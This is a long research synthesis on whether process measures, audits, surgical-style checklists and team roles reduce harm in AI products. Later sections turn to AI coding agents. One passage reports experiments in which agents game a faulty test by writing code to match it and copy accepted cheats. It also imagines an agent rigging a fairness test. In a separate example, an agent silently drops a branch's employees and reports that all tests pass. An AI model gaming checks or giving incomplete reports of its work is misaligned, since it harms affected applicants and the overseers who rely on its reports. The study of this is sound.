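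This argument for diversity doesn't require anyone to notice a problem, whereas the usual one is that people from a group will notice harm to that group. But the benefit came from combining separate models, and the ranking tool's team builds only one. The experiment didn't test whether eight people who argue about a single model also cancel out each other's mistakes. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the models share. If they all underrate women by 10 points because of the data, so does their average.

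The finding is also easy to misinterpret. VentureBeat did so and had to correct both the headline and the text of its report on the experiment. The result supports hiring people who make different mistakes, but it gives a company no reason to expect that a new employee will fix the model's bias because of their identity.

### Companies named in a public audit

Outsiders can also change a system without changing how its developers work. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and found that it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

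*Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), an expanded version of a 2019 paper, reports what happened after the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap in each product's error rate, in percentage points, between the group it worked worst for and the group it worked best for.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
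|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Within 190 days, all three named companies had released new versions that were fairer without being worse for other people. Overall error fell by between 6 and 8 percentage points. These are large changes in released systems, and none of the studies cited so far on checklists, roles or meetings has measured a comparable change.

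The table alone doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvements. Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit had a much larger effect on the companies it named, but they concede that nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. Both may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Buolamwini was also assessing the effects of her own audit.

A later test strengthens the case. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of three companies' products on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon's gap on the same task was now 0.5 points, while Clarifai, which no public audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon's two results aren't strictly comparable, because celebrity portraits differ from the earlier pictures. Still, Amazon's gap was large before the 2019 paper publicly named the company and tiny afterwards, the same sequence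 as at the first three companies.

The improvement was also narrow. Microsoft's and Amazon's products had gaps of about 29 points between groups when guessing people's ages. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors have publicly tested. There are no earlier results for age, so that gap may have shrunk too, and each group contained only 20 celebrities. The suggestion is still plausible, and it also applies to internal tests. For example, a team whose Definition of Done covers carers may never check how its tool ranks older applicants.

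Error rates also depend on which cases are counted. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for women with darker skin in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The companies seem to have improved their products mainly by collecting more varied photographs. IBM built a dataset from pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr, without asking them whether it could use their faces. It improved fairness partly by compromising privacy, the value that practitioners usually put first.

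It is harder to tell whether the audit made anyone better off. Wrongful arrests can result from errors in matching faces, not from errors in guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon paused sales to the police, but this followed mass protests against racism, so the audit was at most partly responsible.

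The speed of the change suggests that the companies had lacked motivation more than know-how, since they could evidently do the work within months once they had a reason to. Nobody outside the companies can tell which internal measures helped, or whether the AI ethics committee that Microsoft set up in March 2018, in the middle of the same period, was one of them.

Attention to fairness can also leave people worse off. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) found that managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to drop AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced disparities between groups.

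### Why company surveys mislead

Experiments and audits cover only a few products, so it would be useful to know whether companies with better governance generally have fewer problems. Several recent surveys seem to answer this, but their findings contradict each other.

The security firm Kroll commissioned a survey of 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers in late 2025. Among organisations with very weak security practices, 89% had suffered a security incident involving AI in the previous two years, compared with 54% of those with very strong practices. Yet in McKinsey's 2025 survey, the companies that gained most from AI reported more negative consequences than others. Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, explains that these companies use AI for more critical work and monitor it more closely. They also do more to reduce the risks, a pattern that recurs in McKinsey's *The state of AI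 in 2026* (2026).

Companies that use AI heavily have more that can go wrong and more reason to invest in governance. The American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It*, based on 500 senior executives and lawyers, reports that organisations that use AI extensively are more likely to have enforceable, documented rules. Because these organisations also face more risk, comparing companies with and without good governance can hide its benefit. In the invented example below, good governance halves the risk of a serious incident at every kind of company.

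| Companies | Number | Risk of an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users with good governance | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Heavy users without it | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Light users with good governance | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Light users without it | 80 | 10% | 8 |

Of the 100 companies with good governance, 17 have an incident, compared with 16 of the 100 without it. Researchers who surveyed these companies without measuring how heavily each one uses AI would conclude that governance is useless.

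Better detection distorts the comparison further, just as feeling safe to report errors distorts comparisons between teams. If the companies with good governance detect 80% of their incidents and the others detect only 40%, the survey will show about 14 incidents for the first group and 6 for the second.

Studies can just as easily overstate the effect of process measures. A company with plenty of money can afford both good security and good engineers, so its security may get credit for what its engineers achieved. In the Kroll survey, the same person reported both a company's practices and its incidents, and someone who has just lived through an incident may rate the practices lower. Kroll concludes that strong foundations "directly translate" into resilience, but it has a financial interest in that conclusion because it sells such foundations.

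McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) has similar problems. Among roughly 500 organisations, those with a clear owner for responsible AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. But governance is one of the score's five components, so the finding is probably partly circular. Organisations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI were also more likely to report that AI had raised their profits noticeably. McKinsey takes this as evidence that such spending creates value, but profitable companies can also afford it more easily.

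The surveys give very different figures for how common incidents are. McKinsey's figure is about 8% of organisations, Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports a survey that found nearly one in three in a single year, and Kroll's figure is 76% over two years. Kroll asked only about security, which should have made its figure lower. The surveys must be using very different definitions, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies this inconsistency as an obstacle to learning from incidents.

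It is also hard to find a comparison group, because the consulting firm EY found that fewer than 2% of companies have no plans for responsible AI measures. Having a measure on paper also means little. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% of almost 3,000 companies report that their board or one of its committees oversees AI, but only 31% can show a dedicated team or resource for governing it. Comparing one year with the next is hard too when the companies studied change. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM's annual study of data breaches draws a new sample each time.

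Public incident records have the opposite gap. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 480 incidents since 2020 with what governance rules require. These records can show what went wrong, but they can't show whether well-governed systems fail less often, because they include only failures that became public and leave out systems that caused no trouble.

A better study would follow the same companies over time, record how many systems each one runs and for what purpose, and have outsiders test those systems. None of these surveys did so.

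### What surgery and safety research suggest

Medicine has better data on the same kind of measure. A surgical checklist works much like a Definition of Done. Before the first cut, the team confirms who the patient is, what the operation is and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many hospitals and governments then adopted the checklist.

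Ontario told its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital began using a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving of deaths.

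Neither study was randomised. The eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and they had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed. The Ontario hospitals started from a much lower death rate, which left less to gain. They also reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without the surgeon taking part. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the eight hospitals changed how their staff worked together, while many of the Ontario hospitals just added a form. A trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) supports this to some extent. Surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist, with training, in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

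There is some evidence that team training reduces surgical deaths. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 74 of which had trained their surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge each other. Deaths fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. But the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both ended at 14. The larger fall may be partly because an unusually high death rate tends to improve anyway. However, hospitals that had been in the programme for longer saw larger falls, which suggests that the training helped.

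Researchers in industrial safety usually assess a workplace's overall culture by measuring safety climate, meaning what employees say about how seriously their workplace takes safety. A meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) linked a good safety climate to employees following safety rules and volunteering for safety work, but found that these behaviours were only weakly linked to accidents. The connection was weaker for outcomes further from the questionnaire, as one would expect from the four levels of effect.

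The direction of cause is also uncertain. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), another meta-analysis, Beus, Payne and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a poor safety climate better than a poor climate predicted later injuries. Employees who have seen a colleague get hurt rate their employer lower. Similarly, if an AI company surveyed its staff the month after a scandal, the results would mostly reflect their reaction to the scandal. The part of climate that predicted injuries most reliably was managers' commitment to safety, as employees perceived it, which fits what AI practitioners say about their own managers.

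None of this applies directly to AI. The surgical checklist reminds people to do things everyone already knows are right, such as giving antibiotics, but a team deciding how much weight to give a career gap has no settled answer to follow. Surgeons also see the patient, want the patient to live and usually learn within days whether they succeeded, whereas the ranking tool's developers never meet the carers it rejects. A mistake in one release can also harm thousands of people in the same way, rather than a single patient.

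This last difference makes process measures for AI more valuable but much harder to study. Researchers in Ontario could count deaths in 200,000 separate operations, while a software company with 25 teams might make a hundred releases a year.

### How large would a trial have to be?

Suppose researchers want to test a package of measures, such as an independent critic and a fairness test with a fixed pass rule. They randomly choose which teams get it. Independent assessors, who don't know which teams those are, then judge whether each release is seriously flawed. Without the package, 30% of releases are seriously flawed. The researchers hope to cut this to 15%, a larger effect than most process measures could realistically have.

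They want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the package does nothing. The number of releases they need in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The denominator contains the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many releases.

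This assumes that every release is independent, but releases from one team share the same people, data and habits. If each team contributes four releases and the correlation between them is 0.2, the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. They then need about 189 releases from 48 teams in each arm. The total of 96 teams is nearly four times the number in the whole IT unit that Hussain and colleagues studied.

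Even if the trial ran long enough to collect 20 releases per team, it would still need 29 teams per arm. It would need at least 24 however long it ran, because further releases from the same team mostly repeat information from its earlier ones.

Rare harms require a larger trial. If only 3% of releases are seriously flawed and the package halves that rate, each arm needs about 1,530 independent releases, or 612 teams with four releases each. No company could run this alone, and competitors would have to agree on what counts as a serious flaw and let outsiders check for such flaws.

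A company with 25 teams could still run a smaller trial, as it could with ethical interrupts. But with four releases per team, it would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious flaws from 30% to 15%. It might therefore abandon a package that had halved that rate. A smaller trial makes more sense for outcomes that happen often, such as a team changing a decision.

Researchers can also get more information from each release by measuring how flawed it is. A tool that shortlists carers 89% as often as other applicants and one that shortlists them 50% as often both fail a 90% limit, so recording only pass or fail loses the difference between them. Using the actual percentages would usually reduce the number of teams researchers need to study.

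Teams normally build different products, such as a chatbot and a fraud detector, and the differences between them can hide the effect of any measure. Cowgill and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving every engineer the same task, with known answers. About 100 engineers per group were then enough to separate the effects of data, reminders and advice. The sample size was still 400 engineers, rather than 8.2 million predictions, because each engineer's 20,000 predictions came from the same model. A company could copy the design by asking several dozen teams to spend a week building a small version of the ranking tool, half of them using the new measures, but it would have to pay for dozens of models it never intends to release.

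## Do these measures still work when AI agents write the code?

Any new trial would have to account for the growing share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, though its engineers still have to approve that code.

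The share elsewhere is lower, and nobody has measured it for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Writing code is also different from directing the work. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

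A team develops AI if its product contains a model, as the ranking tool does. It develops with AI if its software is written by agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A team can do either without the other. Schrader and colleagues' item on documenting AI's influence mostly concerns developing with AI. If the ranking tool's team does both, an agent writing the code may make choices that affect applicants.

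### Choices that never reach a meeting

Suppose a developer asks an agent to retrain the ranking tool on the latest data. The agent finds that one branch has no performance ratings, filters out that branch's employees, retrains the model and reports that every test passes. When a data scientist proposed the same exclusion in a stand-up, seven colleagues had the chance to object. The agent doesn't attend stand-ups, so its choice appears only as one line in a change of several hundred.

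Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) indicates roughly how common such choices are. The company used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. The analysis excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, where people presumably make an even smaller share of the decisions.

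Leaving out the branch would probably count as execution, although it may be the most important decision in the project for older applicants. Measures that shape planning, such as Sprint 0 or a user story about carers, should therefore lose less of their effect than measures that rely on someone noticing a problem while handling the data. One of Boyd's participants became uncomfortable halfway through reading a datasheet. If only the agent reads it, no developer has that experience.

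### Review becomes the bottleneck

A person can still catch the filter when reviewing the code, if there is time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The firms did not complete significantly more work, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. These estimates assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

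The pressure is greater at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls human review "a new bottleneck". Suppose the ranking tool's team of eight used to spend a total of 20 hours a week reviewing code. With 30% more code, reviewing it as carefully would take 26 hours. With eight times as much, it would take 160 hours, or half the team's working time.

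Few teams will spend that long, so they will probably skim the code or have another model read it first. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. When the company tested the reviewer on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate.

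The result also concerns bugs, but code that leaves out a branch office can work as intended. To object, a reviewer would need to know that the office employs most of the firm's older workers, which isn't in the code. A faster reviewer without that knowledge has the same gap that Gogoll describes in human teams.

### People take more of the blame

When an agent's choice harms someone, a person will probably have to answer for it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system, chosen at random. An audit then blamed the pair for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which of them had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility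 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the employee.

The employee got 7 to 13 points more when the teammate was an AI system. This held for both serious and minor mistakes, and whether participants judged someone else or imagined being the employee.

There was no evidence against either teammate, so an even split would give each 50 points. Participants who judged someone else gave the employee 51 to 55 points alongside a human colleague and about 65 alongside AI. Those who imagined being the employee gave themselves 41 to 48 points alongside a colleague and 48 to 59 alongside AI. With AI, the employee's own view stayed fairly close to an even split while observers moved well away from it, which matters because managers and prosecutors judge as observers.

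Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see AI as less free to choose. In the one experiment that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the experiments (publish their plans in advance). The participants were not developers, and they judged an invented loan decision rather than code.

Still, the developer who approved the filter could easily become another moral crumple zone. Nyilasy and colleagues see a benefit in people accepting responsibility, because otherwise nobody might take it. But accepting responsibility helps applicants only if the developer can see what the agent did and has time to change it.

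New roles might help. In their report on a workshop at the XP2025 agile conference, Zhang and colleagues describe AI compliance officers, data governance leads and ethics champions who increasingly work within agile teams. They don't say how many teams have these roles, and they leave the study of what the roles involve to future research. An ethics champion who only goes to meetings will hear about few of the coding agent's choices, so the champion would need to see the agent's logs and have a say in its written instructions.

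Another option is to make people explain code they didn't write. At Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, students in Scrum teams may use AI throughout a project, but each has to explain their code and their use of AI in a 20-minute oral exam. Geger, Rausch and colleagues (2026) describe the exam as part of a course design in *From Education to Evidence*, but do not measure whether it improves the software. A company could try a smaller version by asking a developer to explain one randomly chosen change at each sprint review.

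### Language models as ethics advocates

A language model can also act as the critic. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* gave four agents a short description of a product. One agent wrote requirements as user stories, one checked their quality, one criticised them as an ethics advocate and one wrote up the final version. The paper limited the criticism to two rounds because such critics can keep raising minor issues without ever agreeing on a draft, a weakness they share with devil's advocates.

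The researchers tested the agents on a system that detects fake Arabic reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. For comparison, they interviewed two people, one from each project, using 12 ECCOLA cards, and drew up 21 requirements from their answers. The four agents covered 14 of the 21, and a single prompt to the same model also covered 14. In the paper's conclusion the agents score higher, 81% to 75%, but those figures count a requirement more than once if several items in a draft match it.

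The agents produced 16 relevant requirements that appeared in neither the interviews nor the single-prompt drafts, while the single prompts produced 5 of their own. The agents also made vague requirements testable, for example by setting a 72-hour limit for answering appeals. But neither method included the requirement that people who provide data for the sign-language app must sign a consent form. The agents also omitted the requirement to tell users that the app sends their videos to the cloud.

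This was a small test of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and current models may well do better. The researchers analysed one run per system and judged the relevance of the new requirements themselves. One single-prompt draft included a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but repeating the prompt did not reliably produce this detail. The baseline was also weak, since a half-hour interview with one developer will miss things too. The study shows that models can suggest requirements with little effort, but the effect of these suggestions on decisions is unknown because nobody built anything from the drafts.

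### How cheating spreads among agents

As agents do more of the work, teams rely more on written instructions and automated tests. An agent can read the whole Definition of Done before every task, which few people do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether agents follow such rules. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

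Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An agent working on the ranking tool could cheat similarly by writing code that recognises the applicants in the fairness test and treats carers well only in that test, much as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests.

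Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
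| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The initial rate of cheating also varied. In a later experiment, 44% of agents running the same model cheated before any accepted cheat had appeared in the record.

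A single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests could start the cheating. Of 68 agents who were told this while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Many teams' Definition of Done contains a similar sentence, so a team may write a rule against cheating and weaken it with another item on the same list.

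Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating either. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A warning in the team's chat worked well if it came before the cheat was accepted. Vaid recommends warning the team before code is accepted, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

In these teams, what the system had accepted often influenced agents more than the written rule did. This resembles the normalisation of deviance before the Challenger disaster, but the experiments involved no people. Vaid uses research on human conformity to explain the agents' behaviour, so their behaviour is not new evidence about human organisations. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied even cheats that had been rejected.

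Agents can also start afresh more easily than employees, so a bad norm among them may be easier to remove. Employees who have seen a colleague promoted for cutting corners will remember it on the next project. Among agents continuing in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid did not test whether deleting a cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

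Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the models may rank differently elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments do not show that unfair treatment of applicants would spread in the same way.

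### Cheaper checks or fewer chances to notice?

Some people expect AI agents to make checks on values easier and more consistent, while others expect agents to remove the steps where people used to notice problems. Researchers have tested some of these predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models can draft requirements about values cheaply | Partly supported, on two small systems |
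| Automated reviewers catch what people miss | Supported for bugs by Anthropic's own data; untested for unfairness |
| Agents apply written rules consistently | False for several models in Vaid's experiments; true for one |
| People make few of the detailed choices | Supported by Anthropic's sessions |
| Overloaded reviewers approve changes with less scrutiny | Not supported by Chen and Stratton, who found longer reviews and more comments |
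| Colleagues talk to each other less | Some reports, but no measurement of the effect on values |
| Teams notice fewer problems with values | Untested |

The finding on reviews is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view, but it is not decisive. A review can take longer because the change waited in a queue, and comments about errors in the code don't show that anyone thought about applicants. On collaboration, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which developers who relied heavily on AI tools interacted less with their teams. An Anthropic employee described each small request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

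Meetings such as stand-ups and planning events may also have achieved less than pessimists think. Nobody in the stand-up objected to dropping the branch, and people at the planning events that Hussain and colleagues observed rarely named a value. If people seldom noticed problems anyway, a mediocre automated check that runs on every version could be an improvement.

Agents help most with harms that somebody has already identified. Once the team knows about carers, an agent can test every version for unequal treatment with little effort, as long as the agents writing the code can't see the test. For harms nobody has thought of, a person still needs a reason to look. The team could instruct its agents to stop and ask before they exclude any records, change what the model predicts or move a cut-off. The agent would then have to ask about the missing branch and get an answer from a developer.
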